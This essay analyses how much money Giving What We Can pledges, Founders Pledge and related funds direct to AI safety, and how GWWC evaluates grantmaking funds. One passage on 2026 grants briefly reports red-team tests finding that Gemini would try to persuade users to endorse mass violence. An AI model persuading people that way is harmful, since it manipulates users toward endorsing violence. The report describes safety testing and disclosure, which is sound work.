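Vasco Grilo challenged GWWC in the comments on *GWWC’s 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2025), using CEARCH's work to calculate that the marginal multiplier was 18% of the average, or about 1 for 2023–2024. But he compared the benefit of the last 30% of the budget with that of the whole budget without adjusting for cost. If 30% of the money produces 11% of the benefit, the marginal multiplier is 36% of the average. That gives about 2.2 for 2023–2024 and 2.5 for 2025, which is still low enough to support his general point.

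Whitfield replied that he expected the marginal multiplier to be much closer to the average. The average includes fixed costs, such as running the donation platform, while most additional money goes towards finding ways to win pledges at scale. GWWC has not estimated the marginal multiplier, and Whitfield doubted that an estimate would stay useful for long, because the multiplier would change as GWWC received more funding.

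Grilo returned to the subject in 2026 and suggested that GWWC's larger budget would provide a test. If the multiplier for 2026 was well below 7, the extra spending must have achieved much less than average. Whitfield agreed, but warned that some of the spending might take more than a year to produce pledges.

They also disagreed about when GWWC should stop expanding. Grilo argued that it should keep spending until the last dollar raises only one dollar. Whitfield said GWWC aims for a multiplier of 5 both on average and on new recruitment work, such as pledge booths. One of his reasons, given on 16 September 2026, was that the multiplier is lower under any single worldview.

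### A donor who values only AI risk

Pledgers gave roughly 11–13% of their donations to "creating a better future" in 2020–2022. Applying these shares to the latest estimates gives:

- $15,446 × 11–13% = $1,700–2,000 for catastrophic risks per pledge
- 7 × 11–13% = a multiplier of 0.8–0.9

If 70% of that money goes to AI safety (the middle assumption used earlier for pledgers' total giving), a pledge is worth $1,200–1,400 to AI safety and the multiplier is 0.5–0.6. Giving What We Can acknowledges in *Our impact* that if its multiplier were below 1, it could do more good by passing its funding straight to effective charities. A donor who values only AI safety can apply the same test to the 0.5–0.6 multiplier.

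The answer would have been different a few years ago. Grilo's *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* counted only gifts to "creating a better future" and still found a multiplier of 12 for 2020–2022. His assumptions were more favorable than GWWC's in some respects, since he barely discounted later gifts and assumed that each pledger would keep giving at their past rate until 65. Even so, 13% of GWWC's own multiplier of 30 is about 4. Grilo's result for 2022 alone was 5, down from 29 the year before, because GWWC's costs had roughly tripled.

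The main assumption in the calculation for 2025 is that new pledgers will choose the same causes as past ones. There is some evidence that pledgers' preferences have changed. According to Grilo, GWWC estimated that 45% of pledge donations went to global health in 2023–2024, compared with 65% for human wellbeing in 2020–2022. The two evaluations use different categories and treat large donors differently, and some of the shift may have been towards animals or climate change. But the share for catastrophic risks could now be well above 13%.

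Another assumption is that catastrophic-risk gifts are as likely as others to count as highly effective. GWWC's labels fit AI safety badly, so a donor might prefer to count every gift in the area as highly effective. That would raise the value of a pledge to as much as $2,600 and the multiplier to about 1.2. Both figures would be lower if AI safety donors were more likely than others to have given anyway. Grilo lists this among the questions most worth studying.

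The result also depends on the subtraction for staff time, which assumes that GWWC's staff would have divided their own gifts among causes as pledgers do. If they would have given everything to AI safety, the subtraction would remove nearly all of the remaining benefit.

A pledge is worth less to anyone who thinks AI safety needs money soon. A commenter on CEARCH's report pointed out that people who are very worried about AI may care only about the next one to five years. In Whitfield's model, less than half of a pledge's value comes from the first ten years.

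| Gifts counted | Value credited to GWWC per pledge | Catastrophic-risk part, at 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 years | $4,700 | $560 |
| First 10 years | $7,400 | $890 |
| All 35 years | $15,400 | $1,850 |

The multiplier would fall by a smaller proportion, since the Realised Giving Method counts only gifts that people have already made.

### What would make a pledge worthwhile for AI safety

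The share of gifts that must go to AI safety is the target multiplier for AI safety divided by GWWC's overall multiplier. With an overall multiplier of 7, a donor who wants $2 for AI safety per dollar spent would need 2 / 7, or 29%, of pledgers' gifts to go there. If AI safety receives 70% of the money given to reduce catastrophic risks, 41% of all gifts would need to go to catastrophic risks. Both shares would be higher if the next dollar spent raises less than the average dollar.

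| Overall multiplier | Share needed for a multiplier of 1 | Share needed for a multiplier of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7, the average for 2025 | 14% | 29% |
| 5, GWWC's target for new recruitment work | 20% | 40% |
| 2.5, the 2025 average with CEARCH's diminishing returns | 40% | 80% |

Pledgers as a whole are unlikely to reach such shares soon, but a group recruited from people interested in AI might. GWWC advises its partners to value winning a new 10% Pledge at $10,000, and credits the other $5,000 of the pledge's value to its own later work with the pledger. If 12% of the gifts go to catastrophic risks, a donor who values only that area should pay at most $1,200 per new pledge, well below the $2,100 that GWWC spent per pledge in 2025. If a group gives half its money to the area, the limit rises to $5,000. A booth at an AI safety conference could easily win pledges for less than that,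 though many who signed there might already have been planning to fund AI safety.

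## The Further Pledge, Founders Pledge and company pledges

Some pledges could raise far more for AI safety per signatory than the 10% Pledge does. People who take the Further Pledge may give away half their income, and members of Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, may give millions after selling a company. In 2023, Founders Pledge and its members gave roughly $10 million to five AI safety organisations, about twice what all 10% pledgers probably give to AI safety in a year. But such large grants aren't dependable, and they seem to have dropped sharply in 2024.

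### Giving away everything above an allowance

People who take the Further Pledge first decide how much they need to live on. In the example in Giving What We Can's *The Further Pledge*, the signatory chooses an allowance of $20,000 a year, which rises with inflation. The allowance doesn't cover work expenses, education, existing debts or the cost of supporting children or elderly relatives, so the signatory adds $5,000 for these. Taking home $25,000 requires a salary of about $30,000 before tax, so the signatory gives everything earned above $30,000 to charity.

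| Salary | Gift under the 10% Pledge | Gift under the Further Pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |

If this person's salary rises from $60,000 to $100,000, they give $40,000 more a year and their spending money stays the same. On a salary below about $33,000, they would owe less than a 10% pledger, because they give only what they earn above their allowance.

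Giving What We Can (GWWC) listed 22 Further Pledges in September 2026, compared with 50 in an earlier version of its pledge menu, probably from around March. Very few people leave the 10% Pledge, so 28 people are unlikely to have resigned from the Further Pledge in six months. GWWC more likely corrected the number or changed how it counts.

There seems to be no public data on which causes these people support. The only person with a Further Pledge in Giving What We Can's published member stories is Toby Ord, who co-founded the organisation. He wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, but that doesn't show which causes he gives to. If all 22 gave $30,000 a year, they would give $660,000 in total. Even if they gave all of it to AI safety, that would be only a seventh of the $4.6 million that 10% pledgers probably give to it.

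### How money reaches Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge, a charity started in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to promise to give away a share of what they make from their companies. In its *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), co-founder and chief executive David Goldberg traces the idea to a note he scribbled about founders giving away some of their stock. The charity charges members nothing and advises them on where to give.

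Suppose a founder owns shares that investors value at $20 million and pledges 10% of the proceeds from selling them. On paper, the pledge is worth $2 million. If the founder sells the shares for $5 million, the gift is $500,000, and if the company fails, the gift is zero. After a sale, the founder can put the money into a donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge and choose charities later, so a charity may have to wait for both the sale and the founder's decision.

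More than 2,300 members have pledged over $13.6 billion and paid out $1.9 billion, or 14%, according to Founders Pledge's *Support our mission*. The organisation's *Impact Summary* (2026) puts the amount paid at $1.7 billion, while its late-2025 post *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of* puts it at more than $2 billion. On any of these figures, members have paid less than a sixth of what they pledged. Many have not yet had a chance to sell their shares, so this doesn't mean they have broken their promises.

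It is unclear whether a court would enforce the Founders Pledge. In the charity's *A year of milestones* (2025), entrepreneur Zaahirah Adam calls it "the easiest contract I've ever signed". But the charity counts pledged money as income only when it arrives, because members may send it through a private foundation or another charity instead, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

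Founders Pledge's income varies greatly from year to year. It received £111 million in donations in 2023 and £243 million in 2024. It attributes the growth to its work with a few extremely wealthy donors, whom it calls Philanthropy Partners. In 2024 they gave more than $85 million of the $143 million that went to charities it recommends. Someone who wasn't a member gave another $40 million to its climate fund. Much of the money that Founders Pledge handles may therefore not come from entrepreneurs keeping a promise to give after selling their companies.

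Founders Pledge reports that charities received $31.10 in 2025 for every dollar it spent on operations. This figure isn't comparable to GWWC's giving multiplier, which was 6 for 2023–2024 and 7 for 2025. Founders Pledge appears to divide the full $359 million its members gave by its costs, without subtracting what they would have given anyway. Calculated the same way, GWWC's figure would be about 27 from pledge donations alone.

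### How much members gave to AI safety

Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* reports that members gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023. Less than a third of that, $9.2 million, went to opportunities that the organisation recommended.

Founders Pledge doesn't say how much of the $30.3 million was for AI, but it names the recipients of its larger grants in its accounts. Five of those recipients work mainly on AI safety.

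| Organisation | Main work | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Research Center | Theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend | £2.30 million | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cooperation among AI systems and people | £2.25 million | – |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research and testing | £1.43 million | – |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy on AI risk | £1.13 million | £0.86 million |
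| Redwood Research | Methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy | £0.75 million | – |

The five received £7.9 million (roughly $10 million) in 2023, about 8% of all the grants Founders Pledge made that year and about a third of what members gave to global risks. The full amount for AI safety was probably higher, because the accounts don't name organisations that received less than £645,000. The table also leaves out the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which work on AI among other risks and received about £1.1 million each.

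Of these five groups, only the Center for AI Safety appears among the larger recipients in 2024, so the named grants to them fell by 89% in a year. The real fall may have been smaller, because the total for grants too small to name rose from £3.9 million to £21.2 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on AI and biosecurity, also received £1.5 million.

A few donors could be responsible for the high total in 2023, though the accounts don't show who paid for each grant. Founders Pledge lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its major supporters. He was funding AI safety before Founders Pledge existed, and donors like him would probably support AI safety even without it.

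Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports $10.8 million in contributions to the organisation's catastrophic-risk programme in 2025, up 277% on the year before, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024. These amounts are not comparable with the $30.3 million for 2023, because they cover only gifts to two of Founders Pledge's funds and to charities it recommends. Most of the 2023 total was members' gifts to other charities. The figures therefore don't show whether members gave more or less to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025 than in 2023.

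Much of the $10.8 million had also not reached a charity by the end of the year. About $8.3 million went into the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which paid out $1.7 million in 2025. Some of the rest went to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations and may hold them for decades. That is too long for a donor who expects dangerous AI systems soon.

### The AI charities it recommends

Founders Pledge recommended four AI organisations in 2024, when it published a long report on advanced AI. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* assigns one to each of its priorities:

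- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for preparing society to withstand AI disasters
- The Institute for Law and AI, for helping governments to regulate AI
- The Effective Institutions Project, for coordination among the main countries and companies
- FAR.AI, for technical safety research

Its researcher Tom Barnes had worked on AI policy in the British government earlier that year and became convinced that governments were unprepared. The report argues that companies are racing to build powerful systems without enough caution, because they collect the profits while the public bears much of the risk. Governments could restrain these companies but lack staff and expertise, and large technology companies may gain too much influence over the rules. Donors can fund work that neither companies nor governments are doing.

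When Founders Pledge posted the research on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter disputed the part about companies. The commenter argued that a well-informed company would have good reason to be careful, because AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers. The commenter thought the main problem was that nobody can predict what AI will do once it is widely used, and favored more research over a tax on AI development.

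The commenter is right that companies share the danger, but they still have an incentive to race. A company that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe for a large profit puts billions of other people at the same risk, and it has no financial reason to count their deaths. The recommendations are fairly sound under either view, since testing AI systems and strengthening governments' expertise would help with both reckless companies and ignorant ones.

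### What the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund pays for

Members and the public can also give to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, whose managers choose the grants. According to Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, GWWC accepts donations to the fund but doesn't currently recommend it. In the table below, the 2023 figures come from Founders Pledge and the 2025 figures from its *GCR Fund Impact Report*. The 2024 figures are the fund's all-time totals minus the figures for 2023 and 2025.

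| Year | Contributed | Granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| 2024 | About $2.1 million | About $1.6 million |
| 2025 | $8.3 million | $1.7 million |

In early December 2025 the fund still had $7.5 million to spend. Founders Pledge explained that it had received strong funding late in the year and would give out most of it over the coming quarters.

The fund concentrates on rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, which Founders Pledge thinks makes every other catastrophic risk harder to manage. It pays for unofficial talks in which retired officials and experts from rival countries discuss subjects their governments avoid. In 2024, for example, it joined other donors in giving the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, $300,000 for work on AI competition between the United States and China. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global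 risks* describes plans for such talks and for advising governments and AI companies.

Seven of the fund's ten grants in 2025 centred on AI. They came to about $990,000, or 59% of the total.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security | Talks on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 |
| INHR | US–China talks on advanced AI, and on AI and biological risks | $200,000 |
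| Institute for Progress | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government | $150,000 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Planning new US–China talks on superintelligence | $140,000 |
| Tarbell Center | One journalist's salary and about 14 stories on AI | $100,000 |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Teaching arms control specialists about advanced AI | $100,000 |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | Briefing US officials on the results of US–China talks | $50,000 |

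Two of these grants, worth $350,000, also deal with biological risks. Without them, AI's share would be 38%. None of the seven paid for technical research of the kind the Long-Term Future Fund supported, so a donor who wanted to fund experiments on AI systems would have found little to support here in 2025.

The case for funding talks is mostly that few others do. Donors spend only $1–4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, so a small fund can increase the field's budget substantially. The lack of funding doesn't show that the talks reduce risk. Founders Pledge can check whether a meeting took place and who attended, but it can hardly tell whether a conversation between retired officials made a government more careful years later.

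The fund moved closer to technical work in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five AI grants worth almost $1.2 million, including $200,000 that members gave directly. The largest was $500,000 for FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company reduced Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests for the European Union's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce rules on advanced models in August 2026.

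Apart Research received $200,000 for more tests of manipulation, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable. Founders Pledge reasoned that the AI Office had legal powers but not enough staff or tests to use them. The other two grants funded policy work. Future Matters received about $300,000 to coordinate some 130 organisations, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and publicity to maintain political support for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

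These results are easier to check than those of diplomacy. FAR.AI can run its test again and see whether Gemini still complies, for instance.

### Companies that pledge their profits

A company that takes GWWC's Company Pledge promises to give at least 10% of its profits each year to highly effective charities. A company with $240,000 in profit would give at least $24,000, and one that makes a loss doesn't have to give anything. Signatories can be very small, and GWWC's member stories include a carpenter in Toronto who took the Company Pledge in 2021.

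Whitfield surveyed these companies for GWWC's evaluation of 2023–2024, and about 30% replied. He estimated that they gave an average of $24,000 a year, of which GWWC had caused $4,000, or a sixth, compared with about a third for individual pledgers. The average for all the companies could be well below $24,000 because of non-response bias.

If companies chose causes the way 10% pledgers do, each would give about $2,200 a year to AI safety. It would take about 2,100 such companies to match what the individual pledgers give.

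### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Signatories | Enforceability | Money paid | Share for AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% Pledge | 11,476, including Further Pledges | Not legally binding | More than $50 million in 2024 | About 9% |
| Further Pledge | 22 | Not legally binding | Unknown | Unknown |
| Founders Pledge | More than 2,300 | Unclear | $298 million in grants in 2025 | At least 8% in 2023 and 0.6% in 2024 |
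| Company Pledge | Unknown | Not legally binding | About $24,000 a year per company | Unknown |

In 2023, AI safety received about the same share of the money from Founders Pledge as it does from 10% pledgers. It received more dollars from Founders Pledge because entrepreneurs gave more in total. One large company sale could therefore matter more to the field than thousands of new 10% Pledges.

Founders Pledge members have yet to pay about $11.7 billion of their pledges. If they eventually paid a tenth of that and gave 8% of the money paid to AI safety, the field would receive about $94 million, which is what 10% pledgers would give it in 20 years at their present rate. The timing will depend on when members can sell their shares, and at what price.

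## How Giving What We Can chooses the funds it recommends

Most pledgers who want to fund AI safety can't judge the grants themselves, so they depend on Giving What We Can (GWWC) to choose funds well. In November 2023, GWWC approved two funds for global catastrophic risks, partly because it knew of nothing clearly better. It had helped create one of them. A year later it turned down a global health fund after finding mistakes in the fund's calculations, and a reader asked whether GWWC had judged the catastrophic-risk funds less strictly.

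### Why GWWC evaluates evaluators

The United States alone has more than a million charities, and in 2023 only two people at GWWC worked directly on its recommendations. GWWC therefore relies on specialists to assess charities and checks the quality of their work. It calls these specialists evaluators, a term that covers both organisations that recommend charities and funds that make grants. GWWC counted more than a dozen that focus on impact, and some of them recommend different charities for the same cause. Until 2023, it chose among them by reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors, and nobody independent had checked their work.

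Three principles guide the checks. Usefulness means spending time on questions that could change a recommendation. Justifiability means making only decisions GWWC can defend with the evidence it has. Transparency means publishing the reasoning, including the doubts. GWWC puts these principles ahead of covering everything or treating every evaluator alike, so it can ask different evaluators different questions and end an evaluation early. In 2023 it abandoned its evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing, because finishing wasn't worth the resources at that stage.

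This flexibility saves time, but it makes the results hard to compare. A fund that passed one kind of check may not be as good as one that passed another.

### From a list of candidates to a decision

For its first round, GWWC decided to examine two evaluators in each of its three cause areas. It asked 16 organisations that raise money for effective charities which evaluations would help them most, and six named Longview Philanthropy. Only the Happier Lives Institute got more votes. GWWC also favoured evaluators whose funds its donors already used, which helped the case for the Long-Term Future Fund. It left out Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund but planned to look at it the following year.

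Once it has chosen an evaluator, GWWC sends a list of general questions and asks for documents. It uses the answers to identify the cruxes, the questions that would settle whether to rely on the evaluator. For an animal welfare fund, one crux was whether the fund's scoring of applications reflected how much good extra money would do. The evaluator comments on the cruxes, and GWWC sometimes changes them. GWWC then reads public and private material, checks a sample of grants, compares the evaluator with alternatives and decides. It shares its thinking throughout so that the result doesn't come as a surprise.

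Giving What We Can (GWWC) publishes its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, where evaluators can respond. It announced the first round in November 2023. In the comments, Animal Charity Evaluators thanked GWWC for rare feedback but disputed several points, including GWWC's view of how easily an evaluator can estimate what an extra dollar achieves.

The evaluations are short, averaging about ten researcher-days each in 2023 and 2024. Much of that time went to planning, discussion and correspondence. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* puts the figure at about 20 days for the latest round.

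### The test a fund must pass

GWWC first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities according to a plausible worldview, its term for a donor's values and starting assumptions. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet that standard if GWWC meant it literally. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that GWWC had intended a weaker standard, under which a fund should pass if no other option GWWC had evaluated looked clearly more cost-effective in advance.

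How hard this is depends on the competition. Whitfield (2024), in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, gives two versions of the test:

- Where GWWC already relies on an evaluator, it compares the newcomer's grants or recommendations with that evaluator's.
- Where it relies on nobody, the newcomer must plausibly offer some of the best options for its worldview that donors can easily reach.

In a question-and-answer session in November 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC) accepted that an evaluator could therefore pass even if its work didn't particularly impress GWWC. The only evaluator in an area might just need to be good enough that people with some plausible worldview would still prefer it to the best evaluator in another area.

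That can be a low bar. Suppose a donor believes that a dollar spent on AI safety does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. By that donor's estimate, a fund that spent half its money on useless AI projects would still do five times as much good as a fund that bought nets without waste. The AI fund's advantage would come mostly from the donor's beliefs about AI and very little from its managers' skill.

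### The Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone and made many small grants, mostly for AI safety. GWWC's findings cover the fund's applicants, how it chose among them, its written reasons for grants and its response times.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gives three reasons for recommending the fund. The fund attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for selecting among them, it could use much more money, and GWWC knew of no clearly better alternative for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks.

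The second ground matters because a fund short of money has to reject good proposals that extra donations could pay for. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* quotes Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund. Chan wanted to support between a third and a half of the projects, but the fund was on course to support a much smaller proportion. Chan thought it could use another $2–3 million.

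GWWC also found two significant weaknesses. The fund's managers needed to write down more, better and more varied reasons for their grants, and to answer applicants faster. GWWC blamed both mainly on a surge in applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by someone who had helped run it, reports that the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Half of applicants heard back within 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but a few very long waits raised the average over the fund's whole history to 54 days.

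The writer regretted how the fund had treated applicants but saw no particular reason to think its choice of grants had got worse. That may be right, but the missing notes made it harder for others to check. If a manager approves $40,000 for a researcher and records only a sentence or two, an outsider can see where the money went but can't judge whether the decision was sound.

### Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

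Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which had just changed its name from the Longtermism Fund, was a public fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Townsend, then a researcher at GWWC, read the fund's public reports and much private material. He saw nearly all the reasoning behind several of its grants. For the others, he saw what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some of what its staff had considered. He also read about six other Longview grants or investigations, and read Longview's internal grantmaking guide, its applicant questionnaires and an annotated list of its advisers.

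Townsend looked beyond the fund because many of its grants went to projects that another donor would have paid for. If the fund gives $100,000 to a project that a wealthy client of Longview would otherwise have supported, the client has $100,000 left for something else. The fund's effect then depends on what the client pays for next, which in turn depends on how well Longview advises clients and coordinates with other funders. He saw plenty of indirect evidence that Longview coordinated well but did not check detailed examples.

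Townsend describes two grants without naming the recipients. The first came from the fund itself, after another funder had referred the project. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, planned a follow-up and made some of the money conditional on the first year's results. Townsend looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no significant ones. But because the subject was technical, he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. He could confirm that the argument was logical, but not that those premises were true.

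The other grant was several years old and came from elsewhere in Longview. GWWC knew the recipient and could see what had happened since. Longview had forecast how the recipient would do on several measures, and Townsend judged from public information that it had done at least that well. This is the best evidence in the evaluation because it compares a prediction with a result, but it covers only one grant, which didn't come from the fund.

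Townsend was impressed by Longview's network, its use of experts and its habit of setting out the case against a grant before making it. He also found inconsistencies:

- Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it was considering a renewal.
- At least one investigation barely discussed how large the grant should be.
- Longview had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed threshold for approval, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had both.

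Longview persuaded Townsend that the last of these didn't matter much. It made few grants, so its staff could rank the options against each other. But he saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, which is little evidence of how well it rejects weak proposals.

The fund's public reports also left out the arguments against its grants, although Longview's internal documents usually included them. Townsend blamed GWWC for much of this, because GWWC had written the reports.

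Townsend recommended the fund because Longview's process was sound, its grants were plausibly very cost-effective, its scope suited many kinds of donors and he knew of no clearly better option. The point about scope is partly circular, because GWWC had proposed the fund as a default choice for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, then credited it with being what GWWC wanted in a default. Townsend acknowledged the conflict of interest but still counted this point in the fund's favour.

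### Why each fund got half

GWWC found no justifiable reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than at the other. It therefore recommended both and planned to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them until the next evaluation. Both had shown they could grant millions of dollars a year, so GWWC didn't expect its money to exhaust their good grant opportunities soon.

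| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual recipients | Individuals and small or new projects | Larger organisations |
| Grants for AI risk | More | Fewer |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Likely to pay for work that others would have funded | Less | More |
| Room to improve its process | More | Less |
| Public explanations | Shorter but more balanced | Fuller but one-sided |

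GWWC split the money because it couldn't tell whether one fund was better than another, not because it had found them equally good. A commenter on the 2023 round asked why GWWC had made a similar split in animal welfare instead of letting a fund it trusted manage all the money. GWWC answered that a fund can use money well without using it better than the alternative.

But some donors had good reason to choose between them. A pledger who cared only about AI risk would have found more AI grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, including more that no other funder was likely to make. The Emerging Challenges Fund deliberately supported several causes and required its grants to be fairly easy for donors to understand. Townsend says it was not ideal for people who thought the best opportunities were in one cause or in work that was hard to explain. Before the evaluation, he suspected that some of the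 Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants were more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, but he no longer thought so afterwards.

### What limited the evaluations

GWWC had close ties to the funds it was evaluating. In 2022 it had started Longview's fund, asked Longview to choose the grants and taken charge of communications. Partway through the evaluation, it decided to hand communications to Longview, which removed the conflict only for future evaluations. GWWC, Longview and EA Funds were also part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, at the time. GWWC said that it was under no pressure to recommend EA Funds and that it had openly criticised them.

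GWWC also had limited access to information. Neither fund had expected anyone to evaluate it in this way, and Longview had removed sensitive details from some of the documents it shared, so GWWC had to trust Longview's account of the facts. Readers had to trust GWWC's account of Longview's reasoning because GWWC couldn't publish the details of individual grants.

The two researchers had some experience of grantmaking for catastrophic risks but no deep knowledge of the field. They asked outside reviewers to read a draft of the Longview report, and Townsend later wished he had consulted experts sooner. Two of the three reviewers he thanks worked at Founders Pledge, which ran a competing fund, so they had relevant knowledge and no obvious reason to flatter Longview.

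More time or expertise would have helped only partly, because specialists often disagree about whether a catastrophic-risk grant does good or harm. Much of the work is new, and there are no agreed measures of success.

### A health fund fails on its arithmetic

In 2024 GWWC examined Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which aimed to support only projects that did at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GWWC decided not to recommend the fund (Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, 2024, *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*). It had looked closely at three of the fund's larger grants and found a problem in the calculations for each.

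| Grant | Problem | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | One input had an extra zero | Fell from 42 times GiveDirectly to 12 |
| Second | Used the death rate for all children, though the estimated effect applied only above a certain age | Fell below 10 after correction |
| Third | Assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, with little justification | Fell below 10 at the 25% that Founders Pledge later used |

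The fund's senior researcher had also recently left, and GWWC saw too little internal checking to be confident that the quality would hold up.

Matt Lerner, research director at Founders Pledge, called the evaluation thorough but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass it. He said Founders Pledge deliberately spends less time on small grants of $50,000–$200,000, because making those estimates more precise would leave less time to find other good projects. Rosie Bettle, the researcher who had left, added that GiveWell had later supported several of the fund's past choices. Whitfield replied that GWWC did not object to rough estimates if they showed that a grant met the fund's own bar under cautious assumptions. He thought the past successes came from a limited supply of similar projects and might not continue under a new researcher.

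### Whether GWWC applied the same test

A reader called huw then compared GWWC's refusal with its 2023 approvals. GWWC had rejected the health fund for specific flaws, but had recommended the two catastrophic-risk funds while admitting that it had little expertise and limited information. GWWC's publicity had led huw to think the Long-Term Future Fund was at least comparable to GiveWell.

Townsend, who had by then left GWWC, answered that GWWC tries to give donors the highest expected impact given their worldview, which may not come from the best-vetted fund. Someone who takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously would probably still want to give to the two funds, even if their grant evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. A commenter on *Review of past grants*, a post about a $100,000 grant for a video game, had written more bluntly that anyone who wants GiveWell's level of rigour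 should not give to the Long-Term Future Fund, though they would probably do far less good by giving to global health.

This is a good answer for a donor who has already settled on AI risk. The written rule was also the same in both areas, since a fund's result always depended on its competitors. In 2023 GWWC said it might have recommended Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme if a slightly better animal welfare fund had not existed. By the same logic, the Founders Pledge health fund might well have passed if GiveWell had not existed.

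In practice, though, GWWC let uncertainty count against the health fund but in favour of the catastrophic-risk funds. It turned down the health fund because it couldn't show that the fund was as good as GiveWell, though it said the fund might be. It approved the two catastrophic-risk funds because it couldn't show that anything else was better. But it hadn't examined the most obvious rival, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, so "no clearly better alternative" meant little more than that neither of the two funds was clearly better than the other.

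GWWC also treated the two funds' guesses differently. It objected to the 35% figure in Founders Pledge's third grant because nobody had justified it. For Longview's technical grant, Townsend accepted most of the premises because he couldn't test them. The health fund was easier to criticize because it had put its assumptions into numbers. Reviewers can easily spot an extra zero in a spreadsheet, but they might not notice a comparable misjudgment about how much a research project reduces AI risk.

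Hidden errors affect which projects get money. A commenter named Jason gave an example with 100 proposals that are all worth about 10 units per dollar. An evaluator's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and it funds the 16 proposals that look best. Those 16 will seem worth at least 13 units per dollar each, and about 14.5 on average, though they are no better than the rest.

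Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, replied that the problem shrinks when proposals really do differ a lot. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the part of a proposal's apparent advantage that is real is, on average:

*T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

Here *T* is the standard deviation of the true values and *E* is the standard deviation of the errors. When both are 3, half of the apparent advantage is real. When *T* is 9 and *E* is 3, nine-tenths of it is real. AI safety projects probably differ enormously in value, which raises that fraction. But estimates of their value are also far less accurate than estimates for health projects, which lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

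GWWC's 2023 round raises a similar doubt, because GWWC seems to have treated close calls more leniently where it had less evidence. GWWC turned down the Movement Grants programme for doing slightly worse than its rival on several signs of cost-effectiveness. Yet it recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, even though it judged that the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its process. GWWC could reply that a better process doesn't guarantee better grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund did have the advantage of supporting projects that others were unlikely to fund.

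The test was therefore a fair way to compare options within a cause area, but passing it meant much less for the catastrophic-risk funds than for GiveWell. Donors who hadn't chosen a cause were the most likely to be misled. When someone asked where such a donor should give $1 million, Giving What We Can suggested splitting it equally among its three cause area funds. Under the 2023 plan, the two catastrophic-risk funds would each have received about $167,000.

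huw suggested labelling recommendations by risk or by the strength of the evaluation. Townsend worried that warnings could make a fund look worse than it was. A label could avoid this by stating what GWWC had checked, for example that it had tested the calculations behind a sample of grants or that it had relied on the fund's advisers. Donors could then decide how much that mattered to them.

### Two rounds without a catastrophic-risk fund

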